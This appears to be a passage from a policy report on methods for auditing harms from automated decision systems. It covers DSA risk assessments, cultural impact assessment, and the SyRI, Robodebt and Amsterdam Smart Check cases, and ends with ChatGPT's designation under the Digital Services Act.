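The method selects the set of uses with the highest total, so this use stays in. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, which express the same ranking, the score would be −1 and the university would drop the system. If the university added a fifth right that the system doesn't affect, the original formula would give 1.42. An organisation could therefore improve its score just by listing more rights that it doesn't harm. Ferrigno and colleagues present the formula as a heuristic and plan a fuller model, and their balancing questions work without the formula.

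### A decision tree for rights

*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar legal test into an online decision tree for the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large online platforms to assess their risks and have auditors check the result. The user describes the platform, divides it into parts such as the recommender system, and identifies who depends on each part. For each part, group and right, the user then answers whether the system interferes with the right and whether that interference is provided for by law, has a legitimate aim and is proportionate.

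The user then grades the interference for severity, scope, duration and reversibility. The top severity grade means the interference affects the essence of the right. Separate questions cover well-being and financial loss. Sekwenz and colleagues also keep severity separate from the strength of the evidence. An auditor can then report a harm as potentially grave but poorly documented, whereas a single score combining the two might come out as "medium".

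Sekwenz and colleagues developed the tree in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 participants, but the only reported comparison of grades comes from a simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded a case about AI-generated sexual images while playing different roles. For discrimination, it gave a grade of 2 as the platform, 3 as the Commission, 4 as an academic and 5 as a campaign group. They say this isn't empirical evidence, and the model may have reproduced common expectations of each role. At most, the simulation suggests that users can answer the same questions in the same order and still give different grades.

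The simulation revealed a flaw in one question. The platform graded financial loss 4 while the auditor graded it 2, apparently because the platform had counted its own losses instead of its users'. Better wording would fix that. But dividing a platform into parts can also hide risks that arise from how the parts interact, as Sekwenz and colleagues acknowledge, and rewording questions wouldn't solve this problem. Many harms to culture and values probably come from such interactions, for instance when a recommender promotes whatever a text generator makes easiest to write.

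### Assessing effects on a culture

Planners outside AI have assessed cultural harm for decades. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the voluntary *Akwé: Kon Guidelines* (2004), which cover projects such as dams and mines that may affect sacred sites, or land and water that Indigenous and local communities traditionally use.

Under these guidelines, a cultural impact assessment examines how a project may benefit or harm a community's values, beliefs, language, customary law and traditions. The community participates fully and may carry out the assessment itself. The developer announces the plan, and the parties agree on how to record people's views, including those of women, young people and elders. Assessors study conditions before the project begins, which provides a baseline that studies of AI often lack. They also respect cultural privacy, since some knowledge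 isn't meant for outsiders. The community should have the means to take part and a process for accepting or opposing the project. In the early 2010s, Finland's state forestry enterprise followed the guidelines when it worked with a group of Sámi members to plan the management of the Hammastunturi wilderness area.

Because the method doesn't depend on a severity score, it is little help in ranking a cultural harm against a financial one, but it gives the people concerned a say in whether the harm is acceptable. It would suit a school authority in Hawai'i that wanted to commission a Hawaiian-language AI tutor. The authority could record existing lessons first, agree with the community which stories to keep out of the system, and drop the plan if people opposed it. The method suits a general chatbot much less well, because the chatbot isn't used in one particular place and its developer can't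 negotiate with every community whose language it uses.

Developers of general systems are more likely to turn to *ISO/IEC 42005* (2025), an international guidance standard for AI impact assessments. It asks an organisation to document the reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society, including those from failure and misuse. A companion standard, *ISO/IEC 42001* (2023), lists areas of society to consider, including the environment, the economy, government, and "norms, traditions, culture and values". However, each organisation sets its own impact scales, so two companies could both follow the guidance and still grade the same loss of dialect differently, one as 2 and the other as 4. An auditor should therefore ask for a written description of each grade, dated before the assessment began. For a dialect, grade 4 might mean that most speakers in a panel say they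 have stopped using certain forms of address with their own children.

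## Legal tests, public inquiries and citizen panels as evidence on legitimacy

An assessor can grade the housing office's wrongful refusals as severe without asking whether the office should be allowed to let a model rank families at all. Surveys and vignette experiments can't answer that question, because it is about normative legitimacy. Judges, public inquiries and citizen panels have tried to answer it for several real systems, mostly by reading documents and questioning witnesses.

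### Five questions about the right to decide

Most theorists would ask for the same five things before accepting an automated decision, even though they disagree about where a public body's authority comes from. An auditor can turn each of the five into a question about the project's files and staff.

| Requirement | Question for the auditor | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Which legal provision lets this body make this decision by this method? | Statutes, legal advice (including drafts), tribunal rulings |
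| Defensible purpose | What public aim does the system serve, and would a less intrusive method serve it? | Budget proposals, minutes, rejected alternatives |
| Reasons | Can staff explain a real decision in terms the person could check? | A sample of letters, interviews with the people who signed them |
| A way to contest | Can people find out about the decision, challenge it and get it changed? | Notices, appeal records, what the office did after losing |
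| Accountable officials | Who approved the system, who can stop it, and would they? | Sign-offs, job descriptions, testimony |

Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre in Sydney, submitted a similar list to an Australian inquiry. It asked for clear records of which agency made a decision and how the decision fell within that agency's mandate, and for a public benefit beyond cost savings. It also placed the burden of proof on the agency, so missing evidence counts against the system. If the housing office can't name the provision it relied on, the auditor should record a failure rather than an unknown.

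*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) adds that people justifying their advice must seek out as many and as varied counterarguments as possible, as well as convince those who receive it. An auditor can look for these counterarguments in the project file, and if there are none, probably nobody asked for any.

The auditor should report the five answers separately instead of combining them into a score, because excellent letters can't make up for a missing legal power.

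### SyRI: a risk model nobody outside could check

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to link files from several agencies and flag people for possible benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. Civil society groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

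The judges accepted SyRI's purpose and considered welfare fraud a large enough problem to justify some intrusion. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the judges replied that the State didn't have to prove in advance that the system was effective. They did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to be a proper legal basis.

The outcome depended on what the State hadn't disclosed. The State described SyRI as a simple decision tree that gave points for each risk indicator and flagged people above a threshold. But it kept the model and the indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour, so the judges couldn't check that description or the claim that inspectors had validated the model. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. A risk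 report could stay on file for two years without the person knowing. No independent body reviewed projects in advance, and the committee that advised on them consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

The State had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the judges saw a risk that it would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. They found that nobody could tell whether the State had controlled this risk, which counted against the State under Article 8, though they did not find that SyRI had actually made such a link. Secrecy alone might not have lost the State the case, since the judges mentioned that other legal safeguards might compensate for it. An independent reviewer with confidential access to the model might have been one such safeguard.

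### Robodebt: a debt scheme without legal authority

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year or the period of employment, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns $500 to every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above $100, the system finds an overpayment of

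$$13\times0.5\times(500-100)=\$2{,}600,$$

although the person owes nothing. Robodebt often added a 10% penalty as well.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. According to the overview of its report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), in-house government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A minute to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would be needed. Weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet left out averaging and said no legislation was needed.

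The scheme also failed to give reasons for its decisions and to make them contestable. Debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the first letters to push people online. Some people appealed and won because tribunal members held that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier to do because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions.

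In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt and concluded that its business rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers cited this for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. But officials had given the Ombudsman a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied, and department staff had a good deal of input into the final report. An auditor in the Ombudsman's position should obtain the instructions behind each piece of legal advice and seek a separate opinion. The Royal Commission recommended that departments be legally required to assist the Ombudsman, and that a body have the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and usability as well as technical quality.

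The Australian government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion. After several class actions, the total cost passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

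Personal accountability took longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people referred to the Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions made to it weren't admissible in criminal proceedings.

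### Smart Check: a city that tested and stopped

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city tried hard to avoid repeating earlier scandals. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, and the 15 characteristics the model used did not include gender, nationality or age. The city also consulted experts, ran bias tests, and gave journalists the code and aggregate results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the journalists' account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods.

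The first model's results by nationality depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| All applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

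The measures conflict because the two groups had different rates of applications labelled as worth investigating. If $p$ is that rate, $w$ the share of flags that are wrong and $t$ the share of investigation-worthy applications the model catches, the chance that it flags someone with nothing to investigate is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{w}{1-w}\times t.$$

The table implies a $p$ of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Even with equal $w$ and $t$, the model would flag blameless non-Dutch applicants about 1.7 times as often as blameless Dutch ones. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, but it would have to be perfect to close all of them. The difference in $p$ may also be partly an artefact, since the labels came from past investigations that could have been biased.

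The city then gave training cases different weights according to nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared in tests. In the 2023 pilot, which scored nearly 1,600 real applications, bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations, each about as likely as before to find something.

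Chance could explain some of the reversal. If the model wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors. If the rates were 33% and 27%, the gap would be 2.6 standard errors, which chance would be unlikely to explain. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because the two accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot.

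The city's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the experiment before any of these results were available. Staff presented the plan in autumn 2021, and after members objected, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. The council still wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights "and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure excludes the serious mistakes the model also looked for, but it is relevant to whether the city should profile every applicant.

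The city went ahead with the pilot, but the alderman in charge ended it in November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam returned to using its caseworkers, who had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals in the city's own tests.

### Seven objections to predictive decisions

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) coined the term *predictive optimization* for using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The paper's seven objections to the practice come with a rubric of 27 questions, described in *AI cannot predict the future*. Smart Check is a borderline case because it looked for problems already present in an application, but the objections are still a useful checklist.

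1. Does a good prediction lead to a good decision? Smart Check could suggest whom to investigate, but not whether a phone call or a simpler form would have prevented more mistakes.
2. Does the model predict what the city cares about? It learned from past labels, and the city admitted that those were open to subjective interpretation.
3. Do the training data resemble the people the model will judge? More than half the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", while the manual process flagged about 7% of people.
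4. Can anyone predict the outcome well? In the pilot, the model did about as well as caseworkers.
5. Can developers remove unequal errors? Reweighting worked in tests, but other gaps appeared in the pilot.
6. Can people contest the result without cancelling out the savings? An enforcement officer checked the model's labels, which helps, but every check and dispute takes up staff time.
7. Will people change their behaviour to get a better score? The Dutch State kept SyRI's model secret for this reason, while Amsterdam disclosed its variables.

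Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default unless the developer can show how they avoid these flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they describe reviewing 387 reports, articles and other documents, and claim instead that the systems fail on their own terms. An auditor can test this second claim more easily, by checking whether a system is as accurate, fair and efficient as its developer promised.

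The best argument against rejecting a model by default is that caseworkers have many of the same flaws. They also rely on vague criteria and make unequal errors, and Amsterdam had never tried to correct these flaws systematically. An audit should therefore compare the system with whatever would replace it. The city still has to show that its model is better than caseworkers, and Smart Check did not perform better than they did.

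A second reply is that the first objection calls for a better evaluation, but not necessarily for abandoning the system. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues for treating automated decision systems as interventions instead of isolated prediction tasks. Amsterdam could have randomly assigned applications to Smart Check or to caseworkers, then compared needless investigations, delays and debts. The fifth objection would be harder to answer this way. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, considers it almost impossible to prevent discrimination completely and says people can only really establish it afterwards.

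The default should also depend on what a flag leads to. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who opposed Smart Check, suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. It would share most of the seven flaws, but a mistake might result in an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

### Which failures a numerical test would have caught

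Numerical tests showed that Smart Check made unequal errors and performed poorly. They couldn't resolve the Participation Council's main objection, which was that the city shouldn't profile people who ask for help.

A simple accuracy test would have revealed Robodebt's incorrect debts. The department had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year by hand, so it could have recalculated a few hundred by averaging and compared the results. The 2015 pilots had also shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the system would probably average most people's income without hearing from them. Even if averaging had been right 99% of the time, it would have been wrong in almost 8,700 of the 866,857 cases the government planned to review. It would also still have lacked legal authority, because the law required actual fortnightly income. A test of group fairness might have found nothing, since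 averaging can be equally inaccurate for men and women.

Error rates by district could have shown whether SyRI's model unfairly targeted poor areas. An auditor could have found the lack of notice and independent review only by reading the legislation. Robodebt, the most expensive of these failures, used no machine learning, so an auditor who examines only "AI" could miss a system like it.

### Juries, councils and lay auditors

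Courts decide whether a system is lawful, but the law leaves many choices open, such as which of Amsterdam's fairness measures to use. Some governments put these choices to a *citizens' jury*. Organisers draw perhaps 12 to 24 residents by lottery, adjusting the draw so the group resembles the population in age, sex and other characteristics. Over several days, jurors hear and question experts and advocates with opposing views, deliberate with a neutral facilitator, and write recommendations with reasons. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each considered whether AI should be accurate or explainable when it can't be both. They generally preferred accuracy in medical cases, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice.

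A panel chosen by lottery represents the general public, but it may not include the people most affected. About 35,000 people receive welfare in Amsterdam, roughly 4% of residents. The chance that a simple random jury of 20 would include none of them is $0.96^{20}$, or about 44%. Organisers can reserve places for them, or consult a separate body such as the Participation Council, whose members know the welfare system well but don't represent taxpayers in general.

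Community auditors examine a particular system and report possible harms. They can work individually, unlike participants in the workshops on cultural harm described earlier. In one such study, *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) recruited adults online, taught them about AI bias in a short video and excluded anyone who failed a question about it. The paper analyses 110 participants, although its demographic figures cover 130. Each participant judged up to three of 13 public-sector systems from written descriptions, rating how risky a mistake would be and naming the groups it might harm.

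The average risk rating was 3.77 out of 5. Immigration fraud detection scored 4.33, and a system for optimising renewable energy scored 3.20. Ratings rose with severity grades that were described as expert, but the researchers had assigned those grades themselves. The relationship was also weak. Each extra point of severity added 0.14 to the rating, so the difference between the lowest and highest grades would be only about half a point.

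Participants named at least one group that the researchers expected in 81.5% of cases, but on average they named only 51.6% of the expected groups. They identified 29% of the cases in which parents were at risk. Parents were one of the groups that Smart Check wrongly flagged more often, and the city hadn't tested for this either. Lay auditors can therefore supplement a statistical test, but they may overlook the same groups that the test leaves out.

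In the attitude questions, 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those needs. Many people evidently agreed with both, so neither figure is a firm measure of opinion. Participants had also seen sample answers from a fictional social worker, which may have steered them towards concerns about equality. They didn't deliberate with one another, and nobody asked them whether a government should use the system at all. The study shows that, with some guidance, lay people can distinguish between systems, but it provides little evidence on normative legitimacy.

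### Late rulings, steered panels and minority claims

Courts and inquiries usually act after the harm. SyRI had a legal basis for six years before the judgment, and the Royal Commission reported more than three years after Robodebt stopped using averages alone. Agencies can also avoid a ruling. When one woman challenged her Robodebt debt in 2019, the department recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case. But much of the decisive evidence existed early. The warning about averaging dated from 2014, so an auditor who asked for all legal advice before the launch could have found the problem.

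Organisers can influence a panel through the question, the witnesses and the timing. If they ask a jury how to make Smart Check fair, for example, they have already decided to go ahead with it. They can also quote the panel's contribution selectively. According to a university's press notice, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) covered how the Participation Council gave "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The council did change the design, but it also wanted the project stopped, and a reader who heard only about its input wouldn't know that. An auditor should therefore read a panel's own report and compare it with what the agency did.

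Even a fair panel can't override someone's legal rights. Suppose a panel approves the housing office's model by 15 votes to 3, and the three are applicants who never received the real reasons for their refusals. If the law entitles them to those reasons, the office must still provide them. The majority's view should count for more on questions the law leaves open, such as how long families can reasonably wait for a more careful decision.

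Officials should answer a minority's objection, even though it isn't automatically a veto. The Participation Council argued that Smart Check was disproportionate. The city expected the model to save up to 125 people from debt collection, and could have weighed that benefit against the burden on everyone the model would profile. Elected councillors could then have debated the comparison. Instead, the city told them about the project in the month it planned to start the pilot, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt they were being informed, not asked.

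## What professional auditors did when the law asked about such harms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to hire professional auditors every year to check how the services handle risks to rights, public debate and well-being. Accounting firms have done most of these audits so far. Courts and citizen panels, by contrast, usually examine one system at a time, often after it has done damage.

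### What the law requires

The strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the DSA's official text, each of these services must assess its *systemic risks* at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks fall into four groups:

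- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as human dignity and media pluralism
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Some harms to legitimacy fit under civic discourse and elections. The law's list doesn't include culture or people's values, so a service would have to classify the decline of a dialect, or a user becoming less forgiving, under rights, civic discourse or well-being.

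Article 34 also requires services to examine how their recommender systems, content moderation and advertising affect these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Under Article 37, an independent auditor assesses whether each service has complied.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed audit rules. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. All three conclusions require reasonable assurance rather than the weaker limited assurance. An auditor who can't reach that level must explain why.

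On systemic risk, the auditor must examine whether the service identified its risks appropriately, how it considered their probability and severity, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also compare how the service dealt with each risk before and after it introduced a measure. The threshold for materiality can be qualitative, and auditors may bring in outside experts on fundamental rights. These rules allow most of the evidence described so far, including interviews and workshops with affected people.

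However, the European Commission also tells auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company itself uses. If a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it, the conclusion should still be "positive with comments".

### What the first auditors checked

The first 19 audit reports came out at the end of 2024. Albert reviewed all of them in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, written for the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of the audits. Most conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive or positive with comments. Four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received *disclaimers of opinion*, meaning the auditor could not reach a conclusion. Only X (formerly Twitter), audited by the consultancy FTI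 Consulting, received any negative conclusions on systemic risk.

Albert found that the auditors had mostly checked procedure. Suppose a video platform gives "harm to public debate" a severity of 2 out of 5. In a procedural audit, the auditor checks that the platform has a scoring guide, wrote down a reason for the 2 and linked the risk to a countermeasure. In a substantive audit, the auditor also checks whether 2 is right, perhaps by setting up test accounts and recording what the platform recommends to them.

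The auditors' recommendations were procedural too. Services must assess risks before launching a feature that could critically affect those risks, and in at least three audits the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They didn't name any feature that the service should have assessed before launch. Doing so would have required them to decide what counts as a critical effect.

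In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel examined EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube. For Facebook, EY used the wording of each legal duty as its audit criteria and added "Management's definition" of unclear terms where Facebook had one. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold was seven infringements in a year, after which it blocked the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but found no case in which EY questioned any of Facebook's definitions.

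This made it easy to miss a failure that depends on what the law means. For example, Facebook must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, and campaign groups had complained that Facebook's version didn't stay switched on. EY raised no problem, and Holznagel suggests this was because EY had never worked out whether the law requires the user's choice to persist.

EY examined systemic risk at YouTube. It inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons for each probability and severity grade. It also compared the recommender system's documentation and code with YouTube's public description of the main parameters. This comparison could expose a false description, but a recommender can match its description and still push people towards increasingly angry videos. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, partly because algorithms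 may not always work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. An auditor could still report how an algorithm behaved in a test without guaranteeing how it will behave in future.

Holznagel infers from the wording of EY's report that EY did not judge YouTube's risks for itself. EY may have challenged some grades in meetings without recording that it did. If so, readers of the published report can't benefit from those challenges.

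### No opinion during an investigation

All four disclaimers concerned services that the Commission was already investigating over the same duties. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors not to give a conclusion in many such cases. It said the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor hadn't seen.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. The law lets companies remove sensitive passages from the published version, but that is no reason to skip auditing those duties. Facebook had not obstructed the audit either, since EY reported full cooperation.

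The auditors' argument would also apply to every audit, because a regulator, a journalist or an employee might always have evidence that the auditor lacks. Reasonable assurance was never meant to be absolute. An open investigation is a good reason to test more. The Commission's rules support this by requiring tests when outside indications give the auditor reasonable doubts, although they don't list open investigations as an example.

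A disclaimer also gives the company no recommendations to act on, because the rules attach them only to conclusions that are "negative" or "positive with comments". Bank supervisors, by contrast, expect a bank to take precautions with a model it can't test.

### Two audits of X

The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risk, but X's auditor, FTI, still gave conclusions on X's systemic risk duties. In *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI concluded that X had not fully assessed the risks of each recommender system. X also had a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", which leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a protection, and FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risks.

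FTI also gave a negative conclusion on X's countermeasures. X relied on users to state their own age, and FTI reported that X didn't seem to understand how to measure whether its protections worked, or to think this mattered. The audit summary calls the measures ineffective, but much of the detailed finding supports only the weaker claim that X couldn't show whether they were effective. FTI couldn't interview some of the staff it needed to, and some of the evidence it received was redacted.

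Strictly, auditors should give a negative conclusion only when they have reasonable assurance that the company broke the rule. When evidence is missing, they should give an explanation instead. FTI's approach is still defensible here because the law requires effective measures, and a company that has never checked whether its measures work has little basis for claiming that it has complied.

FTI's team included former regulators, a forensic accountant and a data scientist, and the certificates it listed were in information security, IT risk and project management. This expertise is better suited to auditing controls than to judging whether a feed damages public debate.

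X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, another accounting firm in the European Contact Group. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU laws even require them to do so regularly. But of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round of audits, published in November 2025.

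BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 requirements. BDO reached no conclusion on the 10 under investigation, including the main duties on systemic risk. Its conclusions on another 51 were positive or positive with comments. For the remaining 14, X had reported that the situation never arose, so BDO checked only how X had designed its processes. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, which X said hadn't arisen in ten months. In the previous audit, FTI had referred to suspensions for illegal content, so a sceptical auditor would ask what had changed.

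Both audits of X ended in an overall "negative" opinion, but for different reasons, so a reader who compared only the overall opinions would miss the change. FTI had found breaches, while BDO found none and gave a negative opinion because it couldn't judge the 10 requirements. BDO said the result would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Its use of the label doesn't fit the Commission's rules, which require at least one negative conclusion for an overall negative opinion.

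X (2025) had no recommendations to carry out. In its formal response, it repeated BDO's remark about what the audit opinion would otherwise have been and said it had controls in place for every duty under investigation.

### The auditors' case for caution

The auditors had reasons for their restraint. Nobody had settled what an adequate assessment of risks to civic discourse looks like, and the Commission had told auditors to start from the company's benchmarks. Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, EY would give no legal interpretations, and its assurance report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. BDO warned that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results, that identifying systemic risks is a matter of judgement, and that assessors who rely on known risks may miss unprecedented ones.

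Liability also matters. BDO accepts no responsibility for its report to anyone but X. Albert thinks the unstated reason for the disclaimers was fear that the Commission would later contradict the auditor, who might then face legal or professional trouble. This interpretation is plausible, because an auditor who says nothing about civic discourse can't be wrong about it and still gets paid.

Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpreted the law themselves would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but sees this as an advantage because several informed interpretations could help people reach a consensus. Such disagreement conflicts with the usual requirement that different auditors get reasonably consistent results from the same criteria. An auditor could allow for both independent interpretation and consistency by reporting whether Facebook met its own definition of "frequently" and whether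 it would also have met a stricter definition that the auditor wrote down before seeing the data.

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, and the Commission could have supplied a standard in their first report on systemic risks, but they explicitly declined to give guidance or evaluate compliance. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the report for covering only risks that had already materialised, although the law also covers foreseeable ones. That omission matters most for gradual harms, which may be hard to reverse by the time anyone can document them.

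### Civic discourse in the second round

Two campaign groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy, examined the platforms' own second-round risk assessments in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026). They graded five companies on whether each company considers its own design a source of risk, how broadly it understands civic discourse, whether outsiders can tell if its measures are effective, and whether it is open about who does this work and how outside advice changes it.

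The five-point scale ran from "very weak" to "very strong", with "limited" in the middle. Of the 20 grades, 12 were "weak", seven were "limited", and one, given to Meta, was "very weak".

The two groups found that companies mostly blamed bad actors, such as foreign governments spreading disinformation, and treated the recommender system as a neutral tool that others misuse. The companies discussed civic discourse mainly as a problem at election time. They paid little attention to people who stop posting because they expect abuse, or to minority views that rarely reach anyone, although X acknowledged such effects more clearly than the others. Companies listed many countermeasures but gave no baselines or measured outcomes. If a platform adds a warning label to misleading posts, for instance, a reader needs to know how many people saw and shared such posts before and after.

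These grades are ordinal judgements by advocates who also chose the questions. They published the questions but not how they distinguished "weak" from "limited", so another team might grade differently. The complaint about missing baselines is easier to verify, since anyone can look for the figures. The missing baselines are also a gap in the audits, because auditors are supposed to compare each risk before and after a measure.

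On the same yearly schedule, the third round was due at about the end of November 2026, after all of these analyses.

### Sampling posts and coding them

In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) propose a more substantive method that combines statistical sampling with *legal content analysis*, in which trained readers classify posts using written rules. They also compared the sampling in the existing reports. EY typically tested 25 items from sets of more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. It checked each item for an attribute, such as whether it was correct.

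A sample of 25 is reasonable for checking that an automatic receipt goes out. It says much less about decisions that vary. If a platform mishandled 5% of complaints, a random sample of 25 would contain no mishandled complaint with probability

$$0.95^{25}\approx 28\%.$$

Under the proposal, the auditor would choose a sample to suit each risk. For a risk to elections, the sample would cover the weeks before a vote, in the languages of the countries concerned. If 0.5% of a platform's posts were in Maltese, a simple random sample of 2,000 posts would contain about ten in that language. The auditor could instead draw 300 posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, then weight the results by each language's share of posts to estimate an overall rate.

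The auditor would write a codebook for each risk. The one for illegal content would list the relevant laws. Risks to civic discourse would need specially written categories, which could borrow questions from the decision tree for rights. At least two people would code every post independently, and the auditor would report how often they agreed. A team of experts would settle disagreements. If each reading took two minutes, two coders would need 480 hours in total to code 7,200 posts, or about 12 weeks of one person's work, which a very large platform could easily afford.

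Posts collected before moderation show what people try to publish, but outside researchers usually see only the posts left afterwards, which show what the platform missed. One study that Sekwenz and colleagues cite found that about 2% of collected posts became unavailable each month, which would remove roughly a fifth in a year. An appointed auditor can ask the company for the deleted posts.

The proposal would give auditors the evidence about content that was missing from their first reports, but it hasn't been tested on a real platform. A sample of posts also can't show the effects of ranking, since two platforms could host the same posts while one shows the hostile ones to ten times as many people. To detect that difference, the auditor could sample posts in proportion to their views. The sample would still miss people who have stopped posting, so the auditor would need to interview or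 survey them. The experts would decide how to code each post, but this wouldn't settle what healthy public debate is. If the codebook and the disputed cases are public, though, others can at least see which definition the auditor used.

### What ChatGPT's designation requires

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply within four months of notification, "i.e. by January 2027". It will have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections, and have an auditor check its compliance. It must also give vetted researchers access to data and publish a repository of the advertisements it shows.

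It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of the search function, but many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the chat function may count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, the audit could cover how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not how it responds to a user who asks it to take sides in every family quarrel. Most of the harms to values discussed earlier would arise in conversations without a web search.

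Under the Commission's rules, the first audited period starts four months after notification, and the auditor has a year from then to finish, so OpenAI's first audit report is due by about January 2028. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, companies publish these reports three months after the audit is complete.

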